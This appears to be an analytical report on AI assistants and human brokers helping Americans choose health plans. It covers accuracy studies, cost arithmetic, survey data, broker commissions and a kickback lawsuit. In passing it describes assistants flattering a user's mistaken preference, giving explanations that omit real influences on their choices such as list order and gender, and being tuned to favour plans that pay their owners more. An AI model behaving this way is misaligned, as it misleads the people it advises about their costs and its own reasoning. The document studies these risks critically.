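AI models are good at explaining how insurance works in general. *ChatGPT, What Is a Deductible?* (Langston, Charness and Boot, 2023) compared the Medicare knowledge of two chatbots, two voice assistants and a large sample of Medicare members. *The Potential of Generative AI to Support Medicare Decision Making* (Charness, Boot and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, were over 90% accurate, which was better than the average member and much better than the voice assistants Alexa and Google Home. Current models are probably at least as good.

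This could help the many people who don't know what an out-of-pocket maximum is. But most participants in Johnson and colleagues' experiments couldn't find the cheapest plan, even though all of them had passed a vocabulary test.

An accurate answer can also leave out the most important fact. Eisenberg (2025), in *Should you trust AI for Medicare, Social Security or long-term-care advice?*, asked seven chatbots whether to choose Medicare Advantage or traditional Medicare with a Medigap policy and a drug plan. All seven explained the main advantages and drawbacks well. Eisenberg reports only one factual error, by Claude, which said people have eight months to buy Medigap without answering medical questions, when they have six. But ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Meta AI didn't mention that people who join Medicare Advantage and later want to switch to traditional Medicare, perhaps after falling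 ill, may be refused a Medigap policy or charged a very high premium.

Eisenberg reports one answer from each chatbot in July 2025. Asking again might have produced a different answer, and companies have since replaced the models. A test of current assistants should still check for this warning, because the mistake is hard to undo.

Human counsellors also give incomplete answers. For *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (2025), mystery shoppers contacted SHIP, the free counselling service. In one scenario, 83 of 88 counsellors gave at least some accurate information about the differences between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, but only five gave a complete answer. It would be unfair to call an AI assistant unsafe for giving an incomplete answer when 94% of these trained counsellors also didn't give a complete one.

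The shoppers also asked whether a particular doctor was in a plan's network. About a quarter of the counsellors checked the directory and answered accurately and completely, while 65% gave no real answer, for example by telling the shopper to contact the plan. This isn't much help, but it does no harm, so an assistant that guessed would be worse. An assistant that searched the directory every time could be better than most counsellors, although the directories contain mistakes.

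*It's crunch time for Medicare open enrollment* (Powell, 2025) shows why a plan's network matters. Powell used Medicare's website to narrow 34 Medicare Advantage plans to six, then gave ChatGPT screenshots of the comparison tables for three of them. Each table had more than 34 rows, which Powell had found overwhelming. ChatGPT picked one plan as the best overall value because it had a reasonable premium, lower out-of-pocket costs, and dental, vision and hearing benefits.

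Marcia Mantell, a Medicare author whom Powell consulted, thought the comparison was fair as far as it went, but it didn't cover whether Powell's doctors and dentist accepted the plan or whether Powell's pharmacy was a preferred one. Two of the six plans didn't include all of Powell's doctors, and for the other four the website's instruction was to contact the plan. Going outside the network could have raised Powell's out-of-pocket costs to $13,900, so whether the doctors were in the network might have mattered more than anything in ChatGPT's answer. Powell also didn't work out what a year of care would cost under each plan, so the trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT picked the best one.

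There is even less evidence on employer plans. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT simplified my employee benefits during open enrollment*, a journalist used ChatGPT to go through health plans, health savings accounts and other benefits, and it made the choice feel simpler. But people in Johnson and colleagues' experiments were about equally confident whether or not they had found the cheapest plan, so a choice that feels simpler is weak evidence of a good one.

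### Doing the sum or using a rule of thumb

The main danger with the arithmetic is that a model won't do it unless someone asks, and will repeat common advice instead.

Another customer in *Can AI help you shop for health insurance?* was a 50-year-old in Dallas who earned $80,000, needed both hips replaced and would use any surgeon in a plan's network. ChatGPT advised that bronze plans are usually a poor choice for someone who knows they will need major surgery. The writer then looked up the lowest-premium plan at each level on HealthCare.gov. The two operations cost about $78,000 together, so this customer would reach the out-of-pocket maximum in any of these plans and pay that maximum plus the premium.

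| Plan with the lowest premium | Yearly premium | Out-of-pocket maximum | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $6,901 | $10,600 | $17,501 |
| Bronze | $7,264 | $10,600 | $17,864 |
| Silver | $11,193 | $8,900 | $20,093 |
| Gold | $9,866 | $9,000 | $18,866 |

The gold plan costs $2,602 more in premiums than the bronze plan and can save this person only $1,600 in out-of-pocket costs, so it is $1,002 more expensive overall. Silver is $2,229 more expensive than bronze. The catastrophic plan has a lower premium than bronze and is the cheapest. Bronze and catastrophic plans also let people use a health savings account. At a 22% tax rate, contributing the $4,400 maximum would save another $968 in taxes.

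ChatGPT's rule is sometimes right. Someone with $8,000 of bills might have to pay nearly all of it under a bronze plan and much less under a gold one. The rule fails for someone with $78,000 of bills, because the out-of-pocket maximum limits how much more the bronze plan can cost them. Bhargava thinks people follow a similar rule, and ChatGPT may have learned its rule from the many insurance articles that repeat it.

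GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb in Choukhmane and colleagues' study. Its recommendations clustered around round numbers, and it often suggested fixed rules for withdrawing money in retirement. It also advised people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It used rules of thumb less when the request was more structured, gave full details of the person's finances and mentioned planning over a lifetime. A structured request would probably help with insurance too. It could list each plan's premium, deductible and out-of-pocket maximum, and ask for the total cost in a good year and a bad one.

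Approximate rules do more harm in choosing a health plan than in deciding how much to save. Someone who saves 10% of their income when 11% would be ideal loses little, but someone who follows a slightly wrong rule about insurance can end up in a different plan and lose $1,000 a year. A company building an assistant could avoid much of this harm by making it run a calculator before it recommends anything.

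### Ranking plans for a particular person

When each of two plans is better in some ways, the better choice overall depends partly on how much a person dislikes risk. Mainali and colleagues tested whether AI models could account for this. They used a dataset of questions about costs such as deductibles and out-of-pocket maximums. Each question had four options and came with a description of someone's family, health and job.

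The researchers invented three people with different tolerances for risk: Alex, who avoids it (0.0), Brie, who is in the middle (0.5), and Chad, who is happy to take it (1.0). The dataset's labels linked options to levels of risk tolerance, and the researchers used them to train a small neural network to estimate a level for every option. The correct answer for each person was the option that suited their level. GPT-4, GPT-5 and an older kind of AI system each answered 1,000 test questions once for each person.

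The older system searched for similar cases among 5,000 training examples. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had no examples, only a written description of the person. For each question, the researchers ran the model five times with the right person's description and five times with the other two people's. They scored each option c as follows:

score(c) = votes for c as the right person − votes for c as the other two people

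The option with the highest score became the model's answer. Overall accuracy was 89.2% for both GPT-4 and the older system, and 89.5% for GPT-5. The gap between the two GPT models is about nine answers out of 3,000, so it means very little.

Both GPT models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad but weaker for Brie. If they had answered every question correctly for Alex and Chad, their overall scores would put their accuracy for Brie at about 68%. The older system did somewhat better for Brie. Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate attitude to risk is hard to describe without using words that also fit the extremes.

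The voting method may be partly responsible. Suppose three of Brie's five runs choose plan X and two choose plan Y. If three runs with Alex's description also choose X, its score falls to zero and Y wins with two, although most of Brie's runs favoured X. Answers for Brie are more likely to overlap with someone else's because Brie is in the middle. This is a problem for real advice, since many people are probably more like Brie than like Alex or Chad.

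The larger limitation is that the accuracy score measures whether a choice matches an invented person's attitude to risk, not whether it saves money. If the dataset treated a low deductible as the cautious choice, a model would get full marks for recommending a dominated plan to Alex, such as Plan B at its $3,000 premium, and would lose a point for recommending Plan A, as a good adviser would.

The 89% figure means that GPT-5 can usually tell what a cautious or adventurous person would choose, not that it picks the right plan nine times out of ten. That ability is useful only after someone has removed the dominated plans. GPT-4 did as well as GPT-5, so better reasoning doesn't seem to raise scores on this test, and the results give little idea of how current models would do.

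A related risk is that an assistant will agree with whatever the user already believes. If someone choosing between Samek and Sydnor's purple and black plans mentions wanting a low deductible for peace of mind, the assistant could show that the black plan always costs more, or it could praise the user for being careful and recommend the black plan.

Choukhmane and colleagues examined a similar worry about financial advice, and their results were somewhat reassuring. Following GPT-5.2's recommendations would have moved most people towards what economists advise, with larger emergency savings and more money in diversified funds. The results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. This suggests that these models don't just recommend what people already do.

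But I would not expect this to carry over fully to insurance, because popular advice is mostly sound about saving but often wrong about deductibles. A model can draw on plenty of ordinary advice to contradict someone who keeps all their money in cryptocurrency, but it has to do the arithmetic before contradicting someone who wants a low deductible.

### Explaining the recommendation

Someone who doubts a recommendation will naturally ask for the reasons behind it. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) tested whether the reasons models give match what actually affects their choices. They had seven models choose among five invented family doctors and give a short reason. Each model did this 3,024 times in the main test. The doctors' names, places in the list, patient ratings, fees, experience and other details were varied at random, so if a detail was consistently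 linked to a model's choices, it must have affected them.

Ratings and fees had the most effect on which doctor the models chose. With five doctors to choose from, each had a 20% chance of being chosen on average. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased that chance by 31.4 percentage points, while raising the fee from $90 to $190 cut it by 20 points. Each extra dollar therefore lowered the chance by about 0.2 points, so the better rating was worth 31.4 ÷ 0.2 = $157 a visit. For uninsured patients paying their own bills, it was worth only about $47.

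Some influences were harder to justify. The doctor listed last was 6 percentage points less likely to be chosen than the one listed first, and doctors with female names were 2.5 points more likely to be chosen than those with male names. The models mentioned a doctor's place in the list in at most 4% of their explanations and gender in at most 0.03%. A patient who asked for the reason would usually have received a true but incomplete answer about ratings and fees.

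Most of the models were small, and the only commercial one in the main test was GPT-4o mini, which is now old. Gillani and Baig also tested four newer Claude models on 50 sets of doctors each, under less controlled conditions. Those models also favored doctors with high ratings and low fees, and chose women somewhat more often, but the sample was too small to be sure of the smaller effects.

The experiment didn't involve insurance, so the dollar values don't apply to health plans, but the same kinds of influence could affect advice about them. Medicare plans have star ratings, and a model that weighs these as heavily as doctors' ratings could recommend an expensive plan because it has one more star. An insurer's name could influence the model the way a doctor's name does. The order of the plans could also matter, especially when a user pastes in a list that a website has sorted by premium.

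A user can get a better idea of whether the order of the plans affected the assistant's choice by shuffling the list and asking again in a new conversation. Asking the assistant about it won't settle the matter. If the recommendation changes, something other than the plans' costs and coverage is affecting it, though that may only be chance. If it stays the same, it could still be wrong for the reasons ChatGPT's was in Dallas, so the user also needs to see each plan's total yearly cost.

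## How AI assistants are already used to choose plans

Many Americans already ask AI about health plans, though nobody knows exactly how many. The tools range from ordinary chatbots to software that a broker's agent consults during a phone call, and some never recommend a plan.

### How many people use AI for this

The highest figure comes from a survey of more than 1,000 Americans by eHealth, an online broker, in which 48% said they had used an AI tool to review health insurance options (Casolo, 2026, *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*). eHealth ran the survey on October 7–9, 2026, before enrolment opened for Medicare or the marketplaces, so the figure reflects use before this enrolment season.

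Independent polls find less use of AI, even for much broader purposes. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for any kind of health information in the past year. The poll used a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults, according to the polling firm SSRS. An October 2025 Pew survey, cited by PBS, found that about two in ten adults get health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

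eHealth's surveys may reach people who use AI more than most. In eHealth's *Half of Americans Say They Turn to AI for Medical Advice* (2026), 49% of insured people had used AI for medical advice, well above KFF's 32%. The two aren't fully comparable, because KFF included uninsured people and asked only about the past year. But the gap is a reason to suspect that the 48% for insurance is too high as well.

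ChatGPT's traffic raises the same doubt. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including questions about claims and bills. Even the higher number is only about 99 million messages a year, fewer than the roughly 127 million people who make up 48% of American adults. People also use other chatbots, and use has probably grown since OpenAI published its count in January, but it's still hard to see how nearly half of adults could have discussed plans with a chatbot.

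Some of them may have been thinking of the AI summaries above Google's search results. *Media Preferences of Older Adults 2026* (2026), a survey by the marketing agency Media Logic, found that 57% of its older respondents come across these summaries. Most people who see the summaries read them, often without realising that AI wrote them, so people could also understate their use of AI.

The Hartford, an insurer that sells workplace benefits, surveyed 1,000 workers in December 2025 and found that 17% had used tools such as ChatGPT during open enrolment, according to BriefGlance's *Gen Z Turns to AI for Benefits Decisions Amid Rising Cost-of-Living Pressures*. Workplace benefits can include life and disability insurance, so the share who asked about health plans may have been lower.

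These workers most often used AI to compare options (59%), and 51% wanted personalised recommendations, but only 45% used it to calculate or estimate costs (The Hartford, 2026). So at least 6% sought a recommendation without a cost estimate, which could leave someone with a rule of thumb like the one ChatGPT gave the hip patient in Dallas. Thirty-one percent wanted to be told exactly what to choose, though some of them probably wanted cost estimates too. These percentages are based on only about 170 people.

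Surveys about future use give larger numbers but are less informative. In an eHealth survey reported by BenefitsPRO (2025), 56% of people were willing to let AI help them find the best plan if it saved them time and money, a condition that makes it hard to say no. Media Logic also got 56% for comparing Medicare plans, but that figure counts both people who had already used AI and those who would.

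Employers are likely to use AI more. WorldatWork, an association for people who manage pay and benefits, cites a survey by the consulting firm WTW in which 20% of employers used AI in benefits and 72% planned to start within two years. Using AI in benefits could mean anything from a chatbot that answers questions about holidays to one that recommends a health plan.

### General chatbots

The table compares the four main kinds of tool. The government tools are mostly calculators and directories, not AI assistants, but assistants can use the same data.

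| Kind of tool | Who runs it | What information it uses | Does it recommend a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | AI companies such as OpenAI and Google | Training data, web pages and whatever the user provides | Yes, if asked |
| Voice agent that screens callers | Brokers | The caller's answers | No, a licensed agent handles the sale |
| Tool for licensed agents | Brokers | Plan documents and the customer's needs | Some do, through the agent |
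| Government comparison tool | Medicare and the marketplaces | Official plan data and details the user enters | No, the user compares the plans |

General chatbots give users the most freedom but usually start with the least information. OpenAI says their answers are more reliable when they can use the right documents, such as those for a person's insurance plan, but it gives no figures for how much this helps.

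Providing those documents is a lot of work. The full description of a Medicare Advantage plan, called the Evidence of Coverage, often runs to more than 200 pages, so someone with 39 plans to choose from would need to find and upload about 7,800 pages. In practice, people narrow the list first, as Powell did before giving ChatGPT the tables for three plans out of 34. If they drop the best plan at that stage, the chatbot can't recommend it.

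### Voice agents that screen callers

Most of a broker's Medicare customers call during the same few weeks. *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes how eHealth struggled with the volume of calls and turned to Alice, a voice agent made by Regal. Alice talks to Medicare members who contact eHealth's call centre and screens them before the sale. An eHealth executive said there were "very strict rules" about what anyone can say in these conversations.

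eHealth's *Open Enrollment Recap* (2026) reports that 24.8% of callers who spoke with the company's AI voice agent enrolled in a Medicare Advantage plan, compared with 22.3% of those who spoke with ordinary screeners.

It isn't clear that the AI caused the difference, because eHealth doesn't say that it assigned callers at random. If the voice agent took more calls at busy times, for example, it may have spoken to more people who were already determined to switch. eHealth doesn't give the number of callers either. If the two groups were the same size, each would need about 2,200 people before a gap this large was unlikely to be due to chance, though a broker of eHealth's size probably had many more.

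Even if the AI did raise enrolment, that wouldn't mean people chose better plans. The higher rate, 24.8%, means 25 more enrolments per 1,000 callers. It would be the same whether those 25 people each saved $500 a year by switching plans or each paid $500 more.

Some callers should keep the coverage they have, such as those whose current plan is still the cheapest and includes their doctors. Those with traditional Medicare and a good Medigap policy could also regret giving it up. A screener who helped these people keep their coverage would lower the enrolment rate. Insurers also pay eHealth for the members it signs up, so enrolment measures the company's success more directly than the customer's.

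In the same release, eHealth reports that people who compared plans with it "potentially saved" an average of $1,676 a year. This is the average difference between the cost of each person's existing plan and the cost of the cheapest plan with similar benefits in their area. The average includes everyone who shopped with eHealth, whichever plan they chose, so it doesn't show whether they chose well. A customer who could have saved $2,000 but picked a plan that saved nothing would still be counted as saving $2,000.

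The calculation also leaves out a large part of what people pay, because it counts only premiums and prescription drugs. eHealth nevertheless says the saving reflects lower costs for medical care. A plan with cheap drugs and expensive hospital stays would therefore look better than it is. The average out-of-pocket maximum in the plans eHealth's customers chose rose from $5,749 for 2025 to $6,153 for 2026, so they could pay about $400 more in a year when they need a lot of care. The increase may only reflect what insurers were offering, but an estimate of savings should account for it.

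### Tools that help licensed agents

Some brokers give AI tools to their agents instead of their customers. GoHealth's *Harnessing AI To Enhance Medicare Enrollment* describes two tools that the broker's agents used in late 2024. One of them, PlanGPT, is built on a large language model. An agent types a question, such as whether a plan restricts a certain treatment, and PlanGPT finds the relevant passages in the Evidence of Coverage for up to three plans. The agent then explains the answer to the customer.

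PlanGPT answers questions about plans, while a separate tool, PlanFit, ranks them. PlanFit uses data from millions of earlier customer interactions to match plans to a person's preferences on costs, benefits and doctors. If it learned people's preferences from the plans they chose, it could repeat those customers' mistakes, a danger Bundorf and colleagues warned about. GoHealth doesn't explain PlanFit's ranking formula, so it's hard to know how serious the risk is.

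GoHealth reports that 62% of people who enrolled chose one of PlanFit's top three plans. If they had picked at random from the 42 plans available to an average person, about 7% would have done so. The 62% figure measures how often people followed the ranking, not whether the ranking was right. A tool that ranked the three worst plans highest could produce the same figure if agents trusted it. People could also choose only from plans GoHealth sells, which might not include the best plan for them.

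A GoHealth manager also estimated that PlanGPT, together with other changes, helped cut about 10 minutes from a typical call. Shorter calls are good for customers if the advice is at least as good. In the study by Gruber and colleagues, calls got shorter and people chose better plans. The researchers could tell the plans were better only because they had worked out what each plan would cost, and GoHealth gives no such figures.

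An agent in the conversation offers some protection. An experienced agent might notice that PlanGPT has mixed up two plans, and can ask about a doctor the customer forgot to mention. But GoHealth presents the tool as especially useful for new agents, who are the least likely to notice a mistake.

### What official tools offered for 2027

Medicare's messages this autumn sent people to its Plan Finder, not to an AI assistant. Newsroom America's *Medicare Urges Beneficiaries to Compare 2027 Plans as Coverage Options Change* (2026) describes a November 24 message that advised people to log in, add their drugs and local pharmacies, and check whether their preferred doctors were in each plan's network. The message also told them to look at the "Total Drug & Premium Cost" instead of just the monthly premium.

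This is good advice for drug plans, since the people Abaluck and Gruber studied gave premiums far too much weight. It is incomplete for Medicare Advantage, because the figure includes premiums and drug costs but not doctor or hospital costs. A plan that looks $100 cheaper could cost $1,000 more for someone who goes into hospital. An assistant that ranked plans by this number alone would miss the same costs as eHealth's savings estimate.

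An assistant would also need to account for the limits of Medicare's new cap on drug costs. Newsroom America's *Medicare Opens 2027 Plan Comparison, Flags $2,400 Drug Cost Cap* (2026) reports that people with Medicare drug coverage will pay at most $2,400 out of pocket in 2027, but the cap applies only to drugs their plan covers. If a plan excludes a $400-a-month drug, a person who keeps buying it pays $4,800 a year, and none of that counts towards the cap.

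People who earn less than $23,940 a year, or $32,460 for a married couple, may qualify for a programme called Extra Help, which pays towards drug premiums, deductibles and other charges. That could change which plan is cheapest, so an assistant should also ask about income before it ranks drug plans.

Medicare also plans to direct its members to AI tools made by other companies. In February 2026 it announced an App Library, a directory of digital health tools, and one of its three categories is conversational AI assistants, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). These assistants may not help people choose plans. Under CMS's *Requirements for the Medicare App Library*, developers must disclose their data sources and terms and complete a security checklist. These checks are useful, but an app could pass them and still give poor advice about plans. Members may not realise this,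 because Medicare's website can feature the app as a "recommended option".

MedPAC thinks technology may need to play a larger role in helping people choose Medicare coverage, partly because funding for the free counselling service hasn't kept up with enrolment. Appleby reports that marketplace shoppers have fewer brokers to turn to and face extra identity checks this season. HealthCare.gov still has its cost calculator, but it's unclear whether it or any state marketplace offers its own AI assistant.

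### When the official directory was wrong

Some official Medicare data was wrong in autumn 2025, even though official data seems like the safest source for an assistant. Medicare had just added a directory to Plan Finder that showed which doctors and hospitals were in each Medicare Advantage plan's network. Before that, people had to check each insurer's website, contact the insurer or ask a broker. AARP's *Medicare Works to Fix Tech Glitches in New Plan Finder Tool* cites a Washington Post report that the directory "frequently produces erroneous and conflicting information". Someone who relied on it could join a plan and then have to pay the full bill for a routine appointment.

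The health department blamed problems with the website and with combining the data, and said it was fixing them. It also said the directory's commercial data was at least as accurate as what insurers usually supply, which may be true, but insurers' own directories also contain mistakes. Medicare had given insurers until January 1 to upload their network information, more than three weeks after enrolment closed.

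Provider networks are hard to list correctly even when the technology works. A KFF researcher told AARP that a doctor can be in a plan's network at one office and outside it at another. The answer to "Is Dr Lee covered?" may therefore depend on the office, so an assistant has to ask which one the person visits.

The chance of a directory error also grows with the number of doctors a person has. Suppose 90% of a directory's listings are correct and its errors are unrelated. For a person with four doctors, the chance that all four listings are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. An assistant that copied the listings perfectly would still give this person at least one wrong answer about a third of the time.

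Medicare let people who had relied on the directory switch to another Medicare Advantage plan or return to traditional Medicare during 2026, according to the American Medical Association's *CMS puts patients first by extending enrollments for Medicare Plan Finder*. To qualify, they had to have enrolled through Plan Finder and discovered within three months that their preferred doctor or hospital wasn't in the network. They then had to call Medicare's helpline, where staff would check how they had enrolled. AARP describes it as a one-time chance to switch.

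These conditions would leave out many people who got the same wrong information from an assistant. Someone who had an AI read the directory and then enrolled on the insurer's website or through a broker wouldn't qualify. Someone who sees a specialist twice a year might discover the error too late. People who returned to traditional Medicare could still have trouble getting a Medigap policy, depending on their state and how long they had been in Medicare Advantage.

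An assistant can reduce the risk by checking both the insurer's directory and Medicare's and telling the user when the two differ. Even if they match, both could still be wrong, so the user should call the doctor's office before enrolling and ask about the exact plan and location. The assistant could help by listing the doctors to call and the plan names to give them.

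## Who pays for insurance advice, and what the rules require

Brokers such as eHealth and GoHealth usually get a commission from the insurer when someone enrols, and another each year the person stays. The amount depends on the type of coverage, so a broker can earn more from one suitable plan than from another.

### What insurers pay

Each year CMS limits what insurers can pay independent agents for Medicare Advantage and Part D enrolments. For 2027, the limit in most states is $725 for the first year of a Medicare Advantage enrolment and $363 for each later year; in California and New Jersey, the first-year limit is $902 (Mulcahy, 2026, *Contract Year 2027 Agent and Broker Compensation Rates*). Agents told MedPAC that insurers typically pay the maximum.

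Federal rules set no dollar limit on Medigap commissions. Insurers usually pay agents about 20% of the premium in the first year and 10% in later years, so a more expensive policy earns the agent more. In MedPAC's example, a 65-year-old woman in Arlington, Virginia, would pay $1,860 a year for a mid-priced Plan G policy, which covers nearly all of Medicare's cost sharing, or $1,392 for a mid-priced Plan N policy, which covers somewhat less. The table combines those premiums with the 2027 limits.

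| Coverage sold in Arlington | Agent's pay, first year | Agent's pay, each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Up to $725 | Up to $363 |
| Part D drug plan | Up to $130 | Up to $65 |
| Medigap Plan G | About $372 | About $186 |
| Medigap Plan N | About $278 | About $139 |

Marketplace insurers usually pay brokers a flat monthly amount per member, and each insurer sets its own rate. If an insurer paid $20, a family of four would bring the broker $960 a year in any of that insurer's plans. The broker would have no reason to push the insurer's gold plan over its bronze one, but might still prefer an insurer that paid $25.

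Insurers can also pay Medicare brokers for other work, such as training, customer service or filling in health questionnaires. These administrative payments must not exceed the market value of the work, but CMS sets no dollar limit. CMS believes the payments far exceed the commission for each enrolment. In 2023 it reported that some agents got up to $125 per questionnaire, about ten times what it thought the work was worth. Agents have since told MedPAC that most insurers now pay for questionnaires only in plans for people with special needs.

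CMS tried to bring most of these extra payments under the limit in a 2024 rule. A federal court in Texas struck down those parts of the rule in August 2025, and Mulcahy notes that the government didn't appeal. The older rules therefore still apply. They also exempt agents whom an insurer employs directly.

### Why a payment gap matters

Suppose the woman in Arlington would do about equally well with Medicare Advantage or with traditional Medicare, Medigap Plan G and a drug plan. Her agent would earn up to $725 for the first option and about $502 for the second. The gap is $223 in the first year and $112 in each later year, or $671 over five years if she keeps the same coverage. An agent with 40 such clients would earn $8,920 more in the first year by enrolling them all in Medicare Advantage.

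The choice matters much more to the client, who may not be able to get a Medigap policy later. But the agent has a reason to talk about dental benefits and low premiums and to say little about that risk.

The gap varies from place to place because Medigap commissions rise with premiums. The two options pay the agent about equally when a Medigap policy costs around $2,980 a year, and above that the agent earns more from Medigap. In New York, where Plan G averaged $236 a month in 2023, the first-year gap would be only about $29.

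When two Medicare Advantage plans both pay the maximum commission, the agent has no financial reason to prefer either. This is the main advantage of a limit that most insurers pay in full. But insurers can also pay nothing, and some do to discourage enrolment in certain plans. In July 2025, UnitedHealth stopped paying commissions on more than 180 plans. If one of these would save a client $600 a year, an agent who recommended it would give up as much as $725 in commission, and if the agent left it out, the client would probably never know.

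About a dozen state insurance departments warned insurers that withholding commissions makes plans harder to get. CMS replied that federal law probably overrides the states on this. In a letter to Nebraska's insurance director, CMS pointed out that the law requires it to ensure that agents' pay encourages them to enrol people in the plans that best meet their health needs. CMS has asked insurers to report voluntarily which plans pay no commission, but it won't publish the answers.

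Bonuses can create a much larger gap. An agent in a focus group run by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, remembered an insurer paying about $100 a policy to agents who sold 20 policies in three months. If the bonus applied to all 20, an agent who had sold 19 would earn a $725 commission at 2027 rates plus a bonus of about $2,000 for selling one more of that insurer's policies. Selling a rival's plan would earn the agent only the $725, even if that plan suited the client better.

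When a client moves between two similar Medicare Advantage plans, the agent gets only the renewal rate, so agents gain little by switching people every year. But the agent also earns that rate, $363, when a client stays in a plan that has become a bad deal. An agent who spends an hour checking whether the plan still suits the client may earn nothing extra, apart from a better chance of keeping the client.

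### Evidence that pay changes advice

Most of the evidence on Medicare agents comes from their own accounts. In the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, most said they earned more from Medicare Advantage than from Medigap, and one recalled earning three times as much. AARP's *What to Look for in a Medicare Agent or Broker* reports that they also viewed commissions on stand-alone drug plans as too low to be worth their time. These accounts show that agents notice the differences in pay, but they don't show how many clients end up in worse plans as a result.

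There is better evidence that pay affects whom agents will serve. Some agents told MedPAC that when a plan that pays no commission seems best for a client, they send that person to Medicare's helpline or to SHIP, the free counselling service. SHIP staff also reported more referrals from agents after insurers cut commissions. Sending someone to a neutral counsellor is honest, but it means the agent's help depends partly on which plan the person needs.

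Agents also leave out plans they don't sell. In a 2021 analysis of five metropolitan areas, the Commonwealth Fund found that three large online agent tools each showed an average of 43% of the Medicare Advantage plans and 65% of the drug plans listed on Medicare's Plan Finder.

The most direct test comes from life insurance in India. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent trained people posing as customers to agents' offices. Agents overwhelmingly recommended whole-life insurance, which includes a savings component and paid them higher commissions, over term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies during a set period. Customers could do better by buying term insurance and putting the rest of their money in the bank.

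The researchers also varied what the customers said they believed. Agents tended to go along with these beliefs, even the wrong ones, so a customer with a mistaken preference was likely to keep it. In health insurance, that preference might be for a low deductible.

India then began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on one type of investment-linked policy. Agents responded by recommending other high-commission products that the requirement didn't cover. This suggests that disclosure works poorly if it applies to only some of the products an agent sells.

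These results may overstate the problem in Medicare, where limits narrow the differences in pay and agents must pass a yearly test. But they show that agents will recommend a dominated product when it pays them well. Commissions aren't the only cause of bad advice, since better software improved agents' recommendations on the retirees' exchange that Gruber and colleagues studied.

### The case for brokers

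Without commissions, many people might get no personal help. Among Medicare members aged 65 and over who had help choosing, about 30% used an agent. Most people in MedPAC's focus groups who had an agent went back every year. An agent who calls each autumn can reach clients who would never open a letter or log in to a website. Such people were very hard to reach in the field trials.

SHIP has no conflict of interest but couldn't easily replace these agents. In a study that MedPAC cites, researchers posing as Medicare members phoned 131 SHIP sites, and nearly 47% of their calls went unanswered or unreturned. One local office had no appointments left three weeks into the 2025 enrolment season.

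Some agents also told MedPAC that they think about their income over many years. A client who is happy with a Medigap policy tends to keep it, and the agent collects renewal commissions without much more work. Others said they enrol long-standing clients in plans that pay no commission. Agents have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, but a broker who depends on repeat business does stand to lose clients by giving bad advice.

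A researcher at KFF told AARP that people should "trust but verify" what a broker tells them. That is sensible for anyone who can check, but the experiments on plan choice suggest that the people who most need a broker will find checking hardest.

### The Justice Department's case

The Justice Department's *Complaint in Partial Intervention of the United States of America*, filed in May 2025, accuses the large insurers Aetna, Humana and Elevance Health (formerly Anthem) of paying the large brokers eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote to steer people into the insurers' Medicare Advantage plans. Andrew Shea, a whistleblower who had worked at eHealth, began the case in 2021.

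The government alleges that from 2016 to at least 2021 the insurers paid hundreds of millions of dollars in kickbacks disguised as marketing payments. In one alleged deal, SelectQuote offered to produce 4,210 Humana sales for $742,500, or about $176 each, on top of ordinary commissions. In return for such payments, the brokers allegedly set up teams to sell only one insurer's plans and sometimes refused to sell plans from insurers that paid too little. They also allegedly raised their software's scores for calls likely to benefit a paying insurer.

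The government also alleges that Aetna and Humana pressed the brokers to enrol fewer people under 65 who have Medicare because of a disability, since the insurers saw them as expensive. The brokers allegedly avoided these people's calls and removed online enrolment buttons.

The defendants deny breaking the law. They argue that Congress and CMS allowed the marketing payments, and cite 2009 guidelines in which Medicare defined marketing to include steering someone towards a plan. They also argue that the kickback law doesn't cover enrolment in a Medicare Advantage plan, and that the government hasn't shown that the payments exceeded market value. In its formal answer, eHealth (2026) admits that some of the internal messages the government quotes are genuine but denies that the complaint describes them fairly.

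In March 2026, Judge Casper allowed all the kickback and discrimination claims to go ahead and dismissed only a claim for unjust enrichment (Casper, 2026, *Memorandum and Order*). At that stage, a judge must assume that the government's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. Casper concluded that they would, because a payment for enrolments can be illegal even if it is labelled marketing in the contract. eHealth told Becker's that it was disappointed and denied the allegations (*Judge rules Aetna, Elevance, Humana must face Medicare kickback allegations*).

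The defendants then asked Casper to reconsider whether a Medicare Advantage plan counts as an "item" or "service" under the kickback law. The Justice Department opposed the request in *The United States’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Partial Reconsideration* (2026). It also agreed in June to let Shea drop the remaining claims, including those against a fourth insurer, WellCare, according to its *Notice of the United States’ Consent to Dismissal of Non-Intervened Claims* (2026).

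By August 2026 the two sides were exchanging evidence. In eHealth's *Reply in Further Support of Defendants’ Motion to Unseal All Pre-Intervention Filings* (2026), the defendants complain that the government won't identify any payment as a kickback or name anyone who was harmed. They also say Shea photographed confidential eHealth files, including messages with its lawyers.

No court has found that any of these companies steered customers illegally. Even a verdict for the government wouldn't necessarily show how much customers lost, because that depends on what each person would have paid in another plan.

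### How a chatbot can acquire the same conflict

Referral fees could give the company that runs a chatbot a financial reason to favour one type of plan. Medicare insurers can pay up to $100 for referring someone to a Medicare Advantage plan and $25 for a drug plan, whether or not the person enrols. If the company earned the maximum fee on 100,000 users for whom either option was reasonable, it would make $10 million by sending them all to Medicare Advantage and $2.5 million by sending them all to drug plans.

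Ownership of the assistant can have the same effect. An insurer's assistant may offer only that insurer's plans, and a broker's may offer only plans that pay the broker. The owner could also add a few points to the score of a better-paying plan, much as the brokers allegedly did with phone calls. A human agent might forgo a bonus when a client obviously needs a different plan, but the software would add the extra points for every client.

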